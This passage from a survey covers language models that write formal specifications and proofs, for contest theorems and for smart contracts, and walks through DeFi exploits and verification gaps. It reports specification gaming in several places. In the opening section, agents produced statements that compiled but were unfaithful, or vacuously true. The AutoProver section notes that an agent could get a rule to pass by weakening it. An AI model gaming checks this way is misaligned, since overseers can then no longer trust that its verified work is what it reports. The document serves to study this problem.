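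Cornish and colleagues think the special-purpose translators silently correct false steps because they were trained to produce correct Lean. Wang and colleagues compared two systems, AutoVerus and StarVerus, both using GPT-4o. AutoVerus ranked higher by accepted proofs, since Verus accepted 77.0% of its output and 73.4% of StarVerus's. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's conclusions were always true, and so specified nothing, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

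The closest thing to an experiment comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran their agent with every combination of its three tools. Giving it Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but the share that passed the faithfulness test rose by only 27.2. The rest of the gain consisted of statements that compiled but failed the test. Among runs with error messages, those that ended within two steps produced accepted translations 82.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements need longer runs, which explains part of that drop. The set-up also explains part of it, because a run stopped as soon as Lean reported success. The instructions told the agent to check that the meaning was right too, but the program running the agent did not enforce this.

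None of these studies changed only the reward, so they don't show how much of the weakening a reward causes. The good results of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 don't show this either. Those models translated each statement once and didn't have to prove it, so a weaker statement gave them no advantage.

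## Language models that write properties and proofs for smart contracts

The models in those studies wrote specifications for contest problems, short functions and textbook theorems. Smart contracts that hold money also need specifications, which until recently experts wrote by hand for each project. *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), a post by the auditing firm Least Authority, describes how AI tools are bringing formal verification into security audits.

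Some researchers evaluate these tools by counting the specifications that a prover accepts, and others by counting those that match an expert's. Some test whether a tool finds known bugs, and others whether it finds new ones. A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on another. A prover accepts a specification that is trivially true, an expert's list may omit an important rule, and a famous bug may appear in a model's training data.

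### From a rule to a formula

The Certora Prover is one of the most widely used verifiers for Ethereum contracts. Certora (2025), the company behind it, made its source code public in February 2025. A specification in its language, CVL, consists mainly of rules. This one is for the token contract from the first section, assuming that anyone can read a balance through a function called `balance`:

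```
rule transferMovesTokens(address to, uint256 amount) {
    env e;
    require e.msg.sender != to;
    mathint senderBefore = balance(e, e.msg.sender);
    mathint recipientBefore = balance(e, to);
    transfer(e, to, amount);
    assert balance(e, e.msg.sender) == senderBefore - amount;
    assert balance(e, to) == recipientBefore + amount;
}
```

The variable `e` holds the circumstances of the call, such as the caller and the time. The rule doesn't fix `e`, `to`, `amount` or the contract's stored data, so it covers every combination of their values. A `require` line narrows the combinations, and an `assert` line states what must be true. RareSkills' tutorial *Certora Require, Assert, and Satisfy* also covers `satisfy`, which checks that at least one execution gets through the rule. This helps to show that the rule is not vacuous.

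In workshop slides, Nandi (2022) outlines how the prover handles a rule:

1. A decompiler breaks the contract's bytecode into simple operations.
2. The prover simplifies these operations without changing their meaning.
3. It combines the code and the rule into one logical formula. Some values satisfy the formula exactly when they meet the `require` lines, let the call finish and make an `assert` false.
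4. Solvers search for such values, and the prover reports any they find as a violation.

The `require` line excludes self-transfers, which would make the rule fail even for the correct contract. With that exclusion, the faulty contract that creates tokens also passes, so the specification needs a separate rule about total supply.

### Where the Certora Prover approximates

The prover checks each rule from every possible state of storage, including states that no sequence of transactions could produce. Suppose a token's `burn` function, which destroys tokens, skips the underflow check on the total supply to save fees. The solver may pick a total supply of 5 and a holder with 10 tokens. Burning all 10 makes the total wrap around to an enormous number, and the rule fails, although a holder can never own more than the total. The developer has to prove that fact as an invariant and add it to the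 rule. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025), in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, had to rule out other impossible cases, such as a contract calling itself when its code never does so.

The prover cannot follow a loop for an unlimited number of passes, so it copies out the loop's body a fixed number of times, once by default. If some input needs more passes, the prover normally reports a failure. The developer can raise the number, or tell the prover to assume that no loop needs more passes. With that assumption and a limit of three, a rule about a function that pays a list of recipients covers only lists of up to three, but the prover still reports the rule as verified.

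Calls to other contracts are harder to verify because the prover may not have the code being called. It can assume that the call may change any stored data, which is cautious but makes many true rules fail. The developer can instead write a summary, a short description that the prover uses in place of the call, or have the prover try the contracts it knows. Some summaries assume that the other contract never calls back, so the proof does not cover re-entrancy. Certora's *Prover Release Notes* describe a stricter option, a "strong" invariant, which the prover checks just before an unresolved call and assumes again afterwards. A "weak" invariant needs to hold only before and after the whole function.

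The prover also ignores gas, the fee that limits how long a transaction can run, and assumes that two different inputs never have the same hash. A rule normally covers only calls that succeed. For its Rust rule language, Certora defines a violation as an execution that reaches an assertion without a panic when the assertion's condition is false. A `transfer` function that rejected every call would therefore violate neither assertion in the rule above.

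### The Move Prover

Move is a contract language that first appeared in 2020 for the since-abandoned Diem blockchain and now runs on Aptos and Sui. Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini note in *Formal Verification in Solidity and Move* that Move's designers had verification in mind, whereas Solidity's quirks make verification hard. Developers write Move specifications in a companion language, mostly with three kinds of clause. An `ensures` clause is a postcondition, a `modifies` clause names the stored data a function may change, and the `aborts_if` clauses list the conditions under which the function fails.

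*Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (Fu, Xu and Kim, 2025) uses a simple coin as an example. The coin's `transfer` function fails if either account is missing, the sender's balance is too low, the recipient's balance would overflow, or the sender and recipient are the same. Because the specification's `aborts_if` clauses must cover every failure, a function that rejected all transfers would not satisfy them. Self-transfers are also harmless here because the code rejects them and the specification includes that failure.

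The Move Prover translates Move code and its specification into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification tools. Boogie generates formulas, and Z3 or cvc5 tries to solve them. If a clause fails, the prover translates the counterexample back into a trace through the Move source, which a developer or a language model can read. The author normally supplies loop invariants, so the result doesn't depend on a limit on the number of iterations.

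### Agreement with provers and with experts

Fu and colleagues built MSG, a tool that writes specifications for existing Move code. Separate language-model agents write the abort conditions, the `modifies` clauses, the postconditions and the loop invariants, and another agent combines their output. The Move Prover checks the result, and any error message or counterexample goes into the next prompt, for up to five rounds.

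MSG ran three times with OpenAI's o3-mini on each of 357 functions from the Aptos libraries. A function counted as a success if the prover accepted a specification from any run. MSG succeeded on 300 functions, or 84%. It succeeded on 71% without the prover's feedback, and a simpler version that requested every kind of clause in one prompt succeeded on 54%.

MSG writes its specifications by reading the code, so the prover can accept a specification that accurately describes a bug. If a withdrawal function charged its fee twice, for example, a specification that included the double fee would pass. Comparing MSG's specifications with human ones is therefore more informative than checking whether the prover accepts them. Aptos engineers had already specified many of the functions, and MSG's specifications implied 82% of their clauses. Most of the missing clauses were abort conditions in functions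 with deeply nested calls. MSG also wrote 291 clauses that the engineers had not. These are all true of the code and might catch a harmful change later, but the study does not measure how many of them are important.

In *PropertyGPT*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) reuse properties that experts wrote for other contracts. They collected 623 properties from 23 projects that Certora had audited, and indexed them by the code they describe. Given a new function, PropertyGPT finds similar code and prompts GPT-4 to adapt each property attached to it. If a new property does not compile, GPT-4 revises it using the compiler's error, up to nine times. These revisions raised the share that compiled from 63% to 87%. Another check looks for properties that compile but never call the function they are supposed to test.

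Liu and colleagues compared PropertyGPT with the experts on 90 properties held back from nine projects. On average, it reproduced 80% of the experts' properties for a project, and 64% of the properties it wrote matched an expert's. Two of the researchers judged the matches by hand, with a third to settle disagreements, because no tool could compare the two specification languages.

PropertyGPT reproduced all of the experts' properties for four projects but only one in ten for OpenZeppelin's library. Nearly every project imports that library instead of rewriting it, so PropertyGPT's collection of examples held little similar code. Developers with unusual contracts, who need the most help, would probably have the same problem. For Opyn, an options-trading protocol, 11 of the 16 generated properties that matched none of the experts' were still true of the contract.

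### Known bugs and new ones

PropertyGPT also tries to prove the properties it writes, using its own prover. The prover runs the Solidity source with symbols in place of concrete values and passes the resulting formulas to Z3. It assumes that every call to a contract already on the blockchain succeeds and may return any value. When a proof fails, the prover runs a depth-limited search for a concrete violation, with at most five passes through a loop. A person then examines what it finds.

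Liu and colleagues tested PropertyGPT on 13 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and it detected nine. The best of the other tools they ran, which also uses a language model, detected five. PropertyGPT also detected 17 of 24 past attacks. The researchers selected these from a list of 60 and left out eight attacks that manipulated a price, because simple invariants may be unable to detect them. The result therefore overstates the share of real attacks the method would stop. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of these bugs.

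New bugs are stronger evidence, since no model can have memorised them. PropertyGPT reported 22 possible bugs in four projects that offered rewards for finding them. The developers confirmed and fixed 12, and paid $8,256 in rewards. One project stored envelopes of tokens under an identifier without checking whether the identifier was already in use, so a caller could overwrite another user's envelope. The code violated a rule PropertyGPT had written, which required that no envelope with the same identifier already existed.

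A second case shows how much the person at the end of the process contributes. A contract let a group of validators withdraw shared fees without limiting each one to their own share. Let F be the fees collected, W the fees already withdrawn and a the amount of the new withdrawal. The paper prints the failed postcondition as

F − W = old(W) − old(W) − a,

where "old" marks a value from before the call. The right-hand side is simply −a, so the condition fails for every successful withdrawal, even in a correct contract. If the first old(W) is a slip for old(F), the condition holds for the faulty code and would not have exposed anything. Neither version mentions what a single validator is owed. The bug was real, but the failed condition did not describe it, so whoever investigated the failure had to recognise it.

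### A verdict without a proof

Bartoletti and colleagues tested whether a language model can check a contract's properties without a prover. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a contract and a property in plain English and asked whether the property always holds. The models also had to explain their answer and give a counterexample if the property could fail. The five contracts ranged from a 28-line bank to a 303-line lending protocol, and the researchers introduced subtle faults into copies of each. They established the right answers themselves and left out any they were unsure of. On 667 tasks, GPT-5 was right 92% of the time and GPT-4 63%.

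About three quarters of the tasks could also be written as CVL rules, so the researchers ran the Certora Prover on those 494:

| | Certora Prover | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 375 | 452 |
| False property reported as true | 58 | 24 |
| True property reported as false | 56 | 18 |
| No verdict | 5 | 0 |

The 58 errors in the second row are the dangerous ones, about a quarter of the false properties. The researchers designed many tasks around unusual Solidity behavior, such as re-entrancy and contracts that receive ether unexpectedly, so the prover's error rate on ordinary rules may be lower. They also wrote the rules themselves, and experienced users might have set up the prover differently. Even so, the prover sometimes verified false properties of small contracts.

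One of the errors concerns the 28-line bank and the property that a call to `withdraw` never changes the credit of anyone but the caller. The bank lowers the caller's credit and then sends the ether. If the caller is a contract, its code runs when it receives the ether and can pass the ether to a second contract, which deposits it in the bank. The second contract's credit then rises during the caller's withdrawal, so the property is false. The Certora Prover reported it as true, as it would with a summary that rules out callbacks. GPT-5 answered correctly and described this sequence of calls.

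GPT-5 also reached 92% on the 173 tasks with properties that CVL cannot express, such as whether users can always withdraw their ether. But if GPT-5 wrongly labels a property true, there is no proof to recheck, and running the model again may give a different answer.

### Counterexamples that anyone can run

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, because anyone can execute it. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) uses this to make GPT-5 reliable when it answers that a contract violates a property. The user writes a Solidity test that passes only if the property is violated, leaving blanks for unknowns such as a contract, a list of transactions and an amount. GPT-5 fills in the blanks, and Forge, a standard testing tool, runs the result. If the test fails, GPT-5 gets the reason and tries again, up to three times. A separate check ensures that GPT-5 has only filled in the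 blanks and has not, for example, put an extra contract call where a number belongs.

Bartoletti and Lipparini tried this on 110 tasks about versions of the bank. Neuroforger reported no violations in the 57 tasks where the property was true. Of the other 53, it produced working counterexamples for 48 and missed four. They excluded the last one because its only counterexample needs 2²⁵⁶ − 1 function calls. In this prototype, a person checked the blanks.

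One task was the bank's `withdraw` property, and GPT-5 wrote the two contracts that make the bank violate it. The violation is real but harmless, because the second contract only deposits money that it has received. A running counterexample proves that a contract violates a property, but someone still has to decide whether the contract needs to satisfy it.

Neuroforger returns "true?" when it finds no counterexample. In the experiment, 4 of its 61 "true?" answers were wrong. The method can't express a property like "users can always withdraw", because a counterexample would have to show that no sequence of transactions lets a user withdraw, and a single test run cannot show that.

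### What two audit reports left out

Bartoletti and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the English descriptions of properties from two recent Certora audits, one of Safe, a widely used contract wallet, and one of infiniFi, which pays interest on stablecoin deposits. Where GPT-5's answers differed from Certora's, they looked for the cause.

In 12 cases the English sentence did not match the CVL rule. A rule might assume that the call succeeds, or leave out certain functions, when the sentence included no such condition. In one case the sentence had a strict inequality and the rule did not. The researchers confirmed that the sentences as published were false. When they rewrote each sentence to match its rule, GPT-5's results agreed with Certora's.

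In six further cases, all from Safe, Certora had run its prover on a modified copy of the contract with delegate calls switched off. In the original, an attacker could break the properties by using delegate calls, the mechanism behind upgradeable proxies. The report didn't mention the change, so its readers had no way to notice that the proof didn't match the deployed code. The researchers found the change only by inspecting the prover run.

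GPT-5 missed three violations, two of them because it overlooked functions that run automatically during a transfer, and it miscalculated with numbers in scientific notation. It was more useful for explaining Certora's counterexamples. Certora's prover returns a storage state that breaks a rule but doesn't establish that the contract can reach that state. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for transactions leading there from deployment, it found a sequence for all but one of the infiniFi violations. The researchers could not settle the remaining case by hand either.

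### Proofs and attacks in one loop

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Smart Contract Synthesis*, present LeVer, a system that writes a new contract and tries both to prove it safe and to break it. Its agents work in rounds:

1. A coder turns a description in ordinary language into Solidity.
2. A verifier chooses safety properties, for instance that a vault's balance equals the sum of its users' deposits. It translates the contract into Lean and tries to prove that every successful transaction preserves them.
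3. An attacker runs the contract on a simulated blockchain alongside honest users. It can see waiting transactions and change their order.
4. Failed proofs and successful attacks go back to the coder, and the system turns each new kind of attack into a further property to prove.

The test set came from a benchmark of contract descriptions reconstructed from real contracts. Simulated attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time against contracts that Gemini 3 Pro wrote unaided, and 2.4% of the time against contracts that LeVer wrote using the same model. LeVer proved 74.1% of the properties it generated.

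When Zhang and colleagues removed the attacker, the share of properties proved rose to 81.5%, but 23.3% of attacks now succeeded. The two averages they report imply that the full system attempted about 9.4 properties per contract, compared with about 8.2 without the attacker. The attacker had been adding harder properties, which lowered the share that LeVer could prove but made the contracts much safer. A developer who compared only proof rates would therefore have chosen the less safe system. The proofs helped too, since 10.0% of attacks succeeded when the system had the attacker but no verifier.

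The 2.4% figure has its own bias, because LeVer repaired its contracts against simulated attacks and the researchers then tested them in the same kind of simulation. An attacker who used a different approach might do better.

The Lean proofs are also about a translation written by a language model, whereas the evm-smith proofs are about the bytecode. On 300 sampled tasks, experts accepted 96.7% of the translations, and 97.4% passed a comparison with the running contract. The theorem may therefore describe a slightly different program for roughly one contract in thirty. The translation treats each contract as a closed system, so the proofs don't cover attacks that pass through several changing contracts, such as those that use a flash loan, a large loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction.

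### Certora's own tools

Certora has built two tools that combine a language model and its prover in one loop, and they differ in who writes the specification. AI Composer, announced on 21 November 2025 (Certora, 2025), writes an implementation from a CVL specification and documentation. According to Leybovich's *Certora Launches the First Safe AI Coding Platform for Smart Contracts*, the prover checks the generated code against the safety rules inside the loop, before the code runs. If a person wrote the specification, the model cannot make its task easier by choosing a weaker one.

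AutoProver, launched in July 2026, writes specifications for existing code. According to its documentation, Certora's *Auto-Prove Pipeline*, an agent first reads the contract and a design document to identify the system's components. Other agents prepare summaries for external contracts and write system-wide invariants, which later rules can import as assumptions. For each component, an agent then lists properties in words, and another turns them into CVL rules, runs the prover and revises the rules that fail.

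That last step is risky because the agent could get a rule to pass by weakening it, as in the self-transfer example. AutoProver offers some protection by settling the list of properties before it writes any rules. It also gives its agents about 30 short articles on common mistakes, including rules that hold vacuously. The documentation reports no figures on how often the finished rules are right. Solana Compass' *Certora*, a company profile, mentions an August 2026 comparison with hand-written specifications for the lending protocol Aave v4. Such a comparison can measure agreement with experts, but it cannot detect a rule missing from both sets of specifications.

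AutoProver also saves a file that links each property to the rules meant to express it, and a commentary on each component's specification. An auditor can use these to look for the kind of mismatch that Bartoletti and colleagues found in the Safe and infiniFi reports. Since the same system writes the properties, the rules and the commentary, the auditor still has to read the CVL.

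## Contracts that can satisfy a proved property and still lose money

An auditor can read every rule in a specification, find each one correct and sensible, and still approve a contract that loses its users' money, because a thief can exploit behavior that no rule covers. A vault is the simplest contract that shows this.

### A donation to a vault

A vault accepts deposits of a token, invests them and issues shares, each of which entitles its holder to a part of whatever the vault holds. Suppose that the first depositor gets one share per unit and that everyone after that gets

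shares = floor(deposit × total shares ÷ total assets),

where floor means rounding down to a whole number. A holder who redeems shares receives the same proportion of the assets, also rounded down. An attacker who arrives first can exploit the rounding:

1. The attacker deposits 1 unit and receives 1 share.
2. The attacker sends 10,000 units directly to the vault's address, without calling its deposit function. The vault now holds 10,001 units, and there is still only one share.
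3. A victim deposits 15,000 units. Since 15,000 × 1 ÷ 10,001 is about 1.5, the victim receives 1 share.
4. The vault holds 25,001 units for two shares. The attacker redeems one for 12,500 units, having paid in 10,001. The victim can then redeem the other for 12,501.

The victim has lost 2,499 units to the attacker. Someone who deposited 10,000 units would have received no shares and lost everything.

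The usual property to prove about such a contract is solvency, meaning that it can pay everyone what it owes. If A is the total assets, S the total shares and sᵢ the shares of holder i, the invariant is

Σ floor(sᵢ × A ÷ S) ≤ A.

The solvency property holds after each deposit and after the donation, where the two sides are 1 and 1, then 10,001 and 10,001, then 25,000 and 25,001. It would also hold under any other formula for issuing shares, even one that gave newcomers none, because the sᵢ always add up to S.

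Solvency is a much stronger guarantee for Wrapped Ether than for a vault, because one Wrapped Ether token always exchanges for one ether. A vault's shares have no fixed price, so an attacker can profit by moving the price. In *Formally Verifying the World's Most Popular Smart Contract*, Tong used the solver Z3 to prove that the Wrapped Ether contract is solvent and that its token supply always equals its ether balance.

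### Park's two theorems

A natural next step is to require that no user's action lowers the share price. Park, in *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How*, a guide from 2026, tries to prove this in Lean about a simple model of a vault. Claude Code wrote the proofs, and Park read only the theorem statements. With A′ and S′ for the totals after the action, the property is

A × S′ ≤ A′ × S,

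which compares the two prices without dividing by zero. It has to hold for every action except an investment loss.

The agent could not prove it and produced a counterexample. Alice deposits 7 units, the vault earns 1, and Alice withdraws 7. The withdrawal requires 7 × 7 ÷ 8 = 6.125 shares, which the vault rounds up to 7, leaving 1 unit and no shares. The next depositor then gets shares at the one-for-one starting rate, although the vault already holds a unit that nobody owns. Park's remedy, which is well known, is to add small constants called virtual offsets to both totals in the formula so that neither is ever zero. The agent then proved the theorem in about 150 lines.

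This property doesn't exclude the theft described above. There the share price rises from 1 to 10,001 and then to about 12,500, so no action lowers it. The victim's loss is the existing shareholder's gain, and a property that exposes it has to take the newcomer's side. Park, in *When the Proof Refuses, You're Looking at an Attack*, the second part of the guide, does this by limiting the loss on a round trip. If someone deposits a units, redeems the shares at once and gets b units back, then

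a − b < ε × a

for a small tolerance ε. With ε at 1%, the victim would have to get back more than 14,850 units.

The agent failed to prove this too, and its counterexample was a deposit smaller than the price of one share, which earns no shares. Park asked it to find limits on the price and the deposit that would make the theorem true. Lean accepted a version that requires the share price to be at most P and the deposit a to be at least (P + 1) ÷ ε. Rounding down the shares costs the depositor less than the price of one share, the deposit does not lower that price, and rounding down the payout costs less than one unit. The loss is therefore below P + 1, which is at most ε × a. At the inflated price of 10,001 and a tolerance of 1%, the smallest deposit the theorem covers is 1,000,200 units.

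The limit on the price is the condition an attacker can break, and virtual offsets don't enforce it. With both constants set to 1, the victim in the example receives 2 shares worth only 12,501 units in total, so the loss is still 2,499. The attacker now gets back 6,250 of the 10,001 units, and the rest stays in the vault. The attack loses money, but someone willing to pay can still harm the depositor. Park points to Morpho's Vault V2, which limits how fast the price that depositors see can grow, as a design that enforces the condition.

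Park could find the attack because the model includes an action for assets that arrive without a deposit. A model with only the vault's own functions would have omitted the attacker's main move. The theorems are about the model, and Park leaves the link to deployed bytecode for later. Veridise's *ERC-4626 Inflation Attack*, named after the common standard for vaults, describes a real loss of $9.6 million.

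### Balancer V2

Balancer is an exchange whose pools hold several tokens and issue pool tokens to the people who fund them. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools in its second version and in copies run by other projects. BlockSec's *Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

Certora had verified Balancer's stable pools, the type affected, in 2022. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists what it had proved:

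- The users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can create pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

The attackers used a rounding error that neither property covers. When a trader names the amount to receive, the pool calculates the payment, first multiplying that amount by a conversion rate. V2 rounded the result down when it should have rounded up. If the rate is 1.2, a request for 9 units counts as 10 instead of 10.8, so the trader pays for about 7% less than they take. On a request for millions of units, the error is still less than one unit, so a comment in the code described the expected impact as minimal.

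The rounding error is large in a nearly empty pool. These pools let traders swap pool tokens for the other tokens and owe the pool tokens until the end of the transaction. The attackers took out most of the liquidity this way, then made swaps in which the rounding mattered. This lowered the calculated value of the pool tokens, so the attackers could settle their debt cheaply.

After the attack, Certora named two properties that would have caught the error. Swapping one token for another and back must never yield a gain, and no user's operation may lower the value of a pool token. Both closely resemble Park's theorems. Choosing them alone would not have been enough, because Certora had also replaced the pool's mathematical functions with simpler abstractions, which can hide small rounding errors. For Balancer's third version, which the attack did not affect, Certora proved the swap-and-return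 property only for a simplified pool because the full calculation was too complex for the prover.

Trail of Bits' auditors reported the rounding issue in October 2021 but could not determine whether anyone could exploit it, according to the firm's *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Their 2022 review of the pools that were later attacked did not cover the mathematical library. Trail of Bits now considers the common rule that rounding must favor the protocol too weak, because it misses cases that arise only over several operations. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, nobody could pause the worst-hit pools because the period for doing so had expired.

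### Dexter and Notional

Dexter was an exchange on the Tezos blockchain for trading other tokens against tez, the native currency. In 2020 Nomadic Labs, a company that develops Tezos, proved in Rocq that Dexter's code met a detailed specification of what each function should store and send. One team wrote the specification, another the code and a third the proofs, though the specification and proof teams overlapped slightly. The work exposed payments sent in the wrong order and missing input checks, and the developers fixed both before release.

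In February 2021 Nomadic Labs found that anyone could take money from the contract. Nomadic Labs' *A technical description of the Dexter flaw* (2021) explains that the function for selling tokens had a parameter naming the tokens' owner, and the caller could name Dexter itself. Dexter would then send its own tokens to itself and pay the caller for them. Its pricing formula keeps the product of its two holdings constant, so with X tez and Y tokens, a sale of n tokens pays

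X × n ÷ (Y + n).

Selling Dexter its own Y tokens therefore pays out half of its tez, before fees. Like the self-transfer bug that creates tokens, this fault appears only when two addresses that people assume are different are the same.

The specification allowed the exploited behavior, so the proof did not rule it out. When Nomadic Labs published the proof, it warned that it had not verified "common sense" economic properties, such as that an attacker can't remove another person's funds. Nomadic Labs' *Dexter Flaw Discovered; Funds are Safe* (2021) reports that rescuers used the flaw to withdraw the money and return it to its owners. Nomadic Labs then led a rewrite of the contract.

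The lending protocol Notional had a specification for the right property, but the rule was wrong. In its second version, a user could choose ether as the currency for a special kind of account, deposit the stablecoin DAI, and then switch the choice to DAI. The contract would count the DAI twice as collateral and let the user borrow far too much. Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report* states that the code had been through three audits and a formal check designed to find exactly this fault. Certora ran the check, which missed the fault because it had been written incorrectly. An outside researcher reported the fault in January 2022 and received $1 million. *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, published by Immunefi, which ran the reward program, states that the researcher demonstrated how to take all $26.2 million of DAI in the market. Notional could disable the function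 only because it had kept the power to change the code. It did so within an hour, and nobody lost money.

### An accepted equation that was false

DAI is issued against debt by contracts that MakerDAO manages. Its developers believed that one equation always held:

sum of all DAI balances = debt owed by borrowers + unbacked debt.

MakerDAO's developers had known what they called the fundamental equation of DAI since at least 2018. They thought it could be proved but had not checked a proof. According to Barry and Kirstein's *When Invariants Aren't*, MakerDAO and Certora tried to prove it about two and a half years after the system launched in November 2019, and the Certora Prover returned a counterexample.

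For each type of collateral, the contract stores a base amount of debt and a rate that grows with interest, and multiplies the two to get what borrowers owe. A function called `fold` changes the rate and can set it to zero. Another function, `init`, is meant for new types of collateral and sets the rate to one if it is zero. If 100 units of base debt exist when `fold` sets the rate to zero, the debt disappears from both sides of the equation. Calling `init` then restores 100 units on the right-hand side only, so borrowers owe more DAI than exists.

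An outside attacker could not exploit this, because only MakerDAO's governance and trusted contracts can call the two functions, and governance could already do more damage. Barry and Kirstein planned a fix for deployments on other blockchains. The exhaustive search helped because a prover checks call orders that no developer would choose.

### Flaws that provers caught in time

Ethereum's deposit contract accepts the ether that people stake to help run the network. At first, they could not withdraw it. Runtime Verification's *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* describes how a check of the contract's bytecode before deployment found faults that would have been very hard to repair later.

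In one, the contract accepted malformed deposit messages, such as one of 196 bytes instead of the valid 356. It took the ether but recorded data that nobody could ever use to claim it. The source code checked the input lengths, but the Vyper compiler had not generated the checks needed to enforce them. The team found the fault because its specification covered invalid inputs as well as valid ones. The developers then required a checksum with every deposit.

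The other would have stopped the contract altogether. The compiled code passed a fixed amount of gas to some of Ethereum's built-in functions. If a later upgrade made those functions use more gas, every deposit would fail, however much gas the user supplied. The verification engineers had at first specified the contract's behavior only under Ethereum's rules at the time, so the theorem would have been true at deployment but of little help after such an upgrade. The contract's developers spotted the missing requirement while reviewing the specification, very late in the project.

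Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) discusses another serious flaw that the Certora Prover found, this one in version 3 of the lending protocol Compound. The code left some of a user's collateral out of the total, so others could liquidate (forcibly sell off) an account that had enough collateral. Trail of Bits wrote the relevant invariants for a fuzzer, which found this flaw and the DAI flaw within minutes on a laptop. The article concludes that writing good invariants is 80% of the work and that the choice of tool is secondary. However, Trail of Bits already knew which invariants would fail, so its test was easier than the original discovery.

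### Properties that resist specification

Proving a broad property can rule out many attacks at once. In March 2023 the lending protocol Euler lost $197 million because one function didn't check that users who gave away collateral could still cover their debts, according to BlockSec's *Euler Finance Incident* (2024). For Euler's second version, Certora proved that accounts stay sufficiently backed by collateral whatever operations users perform. Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, in *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, quote Euler's view that this would have prevented the 2023 theft.

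Health depends on prices, however, which a contract has to get from somewhere. Suppose it reads them from an exchange pool that holds 1,000 tokens and $1 million and uses the same constant-product formula as Dexter, so the price is $1,000 per token. An attacker who puts in another $1 million receives 500 tokens and leaves $2 million against 500 tokens, which raises the price to $4,000. The attacker can borrow against other tokens at that price, then sell the 500 back for the $1 million. All of this can happen in one transaction, and the $1 million can itself be borrowed. Even if the lender has proved that nobody can borrow more than 80% of their collateral's value at the time of the loan, the attacker can borrow $3,200 per token without breaking that rule, although each token is worth only $1,000 once the price has fallen back.

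The rule should require the price to be right, but the right price depends on the market and isn't stored in the contract. A developer can prove a substitute, for example that the contract uses an average over the past half hour. That proof doesn't establish whether an attacker can afford to distort the market for that long, which is an economic question. In the slides by Sagiv and colleagues, price manipulation accounts for $486 million of losses, compared with $232 million for rounding errors and $110 million for re-entrancy. Trail of Bits' *Accidentally stepping on a DeFi lego* (2020) describes an early yEarn vault that was vulnerable to price manipulation in 2020, with about $400,000 at stake. The vault's developer disabled the faulty code in time.

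Fair treatment is also hard to specify because it can depend on comparing two possible runs of a program, whereas an ordinary triple describes only one. Suppose two people each own half of a vault that records assets of 100 units, but 40 of these are a loan that will never be repaid. If the vault has not yet recorded the loss, the first person to redeem gets 50 and the other gets 10. A rule against this has to compare what each person gets by redeeming first with what they get by redeeming second. Tools can check two copies of a program side by side, but people still have to decide what counts as fair, since some vaults may accept first come, first served. Once the designers have decided, a prover can help. Certora reported in June 2025 that formal verification had exposed a subtle flaw in infiniFi's redemption rules, which its engineers corrected so that users were treated fairly.

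Proofs can account for an unknown contract, even one not yet written, calling back into the verified one. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (2021) presents a method and a tool, 2vyper, for proving properties that hold even when a contract calls unverified code that re-enters it in any way. The theorem about the 86-byte contract is equally strong.

An unknown contract may also rely on the verified one for something the proof never covered. For example, a lending contract might use a vault's share price to value collateral. OpenZeppelin's *ERC 4626 Tokens in DeFi Exchange Rate Manipulation Risks* warns that donations can move that price. The vault's solvency theorem would remain true while the lender lost money. Verifying several operations or contracts together helps when one team controls them all. Certora (2026) did this for Suilend, a lending protocol, because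 a deposit that is safe by itself can cause insolvency when combined with a liquidation.

Different teams usually control contracts that work together. In April 2026 attackers took $292 million from KelpDAO, which had passed an audit. Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO audit passed 292M left anyway* attributes the theft to the attackers' precise understanding of how LayerZero, a service that carries messages between blockchains, verifies them. The attackers then used a third project, the lending protocol Aave, to extract the money. A proof about KelpDAO's contract alone would have had to assume that the messages reaching it were genuine.

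## Cryptographic libraries and messaging protocols

Cryptographic protocols are meant to justify assumptions such as the one about KelpDAO's incoming messages. Language models now help prove theorems about these protocols and the libraries that implement them. Some copies of these libraries are stored where nobody can update them, such as in a chip's permanent memory.

### Three kinds of proof

A company that describes its cryptography as verified may mean any of three things.

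The first is functional correctness, meaning that the code computes exactly the function a standard defines. The cipher ChaCha20, for example, turns a key and a nonce (a number that the sender must use only once) into a stream of random-looking bits s. The ciphertext of a message m is m ⊕ s, which is m with a bit flipped wherever s has a 1. A proof of functional correctness shows that the program returns this result for every key, nonce and message. It does not show that the cipher itself is secure.

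A symbolic proof covers a protocol and assumes that the cryptography inside it is perfect. positive-intentions' *ProVerif Verification*, the documentation of a small messaging project, describes the usual attacker, who can intercept, change and send any message on the network but cannot break the ciphers. A tool then searches for a sequence of steps that gives the attacker a secret.

A man-in-the-middle attack can succeed without breaking any cipher. When Alice and Bob agree on a key with the Diffie–Hellman method, Alice picks a secret a and sends gᵃ, Bob picks b and sends gᵇ, and both compute gᵃᵇ. An attacker between them can replace both messages with gˣ. Alice then computes gᵃˣ, which the attacker can also compute from gᵃ and x. Symbolic Software (2026), an auditing firm, found the same weakness when it ran its tool Verifpal on Signal's messaging protocol. If an attacker can replace both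 people's long-term identity keys, confidentiality and authentication fail for all three messages in the test. The firm says this is expected because the protocol depends on users having the right identity keys.

A computational proof works with actual bits. The attacker can be any program that runs within a stated time, and the proof limits its chance of success. Suppose that each message m carries an n-bit tag F(k, m), computed with a secret key k, and that an attacker who has seen some tags makes q attempts to forge one for a new message. If F were a truly random function, each attempt would succeed with probability 1/2ⁿ. Let ε be the greatest advantage that any program of similar running time has in telling F from a random function. Then

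probability of a forgery ≤ ε + q/2ⁿ.

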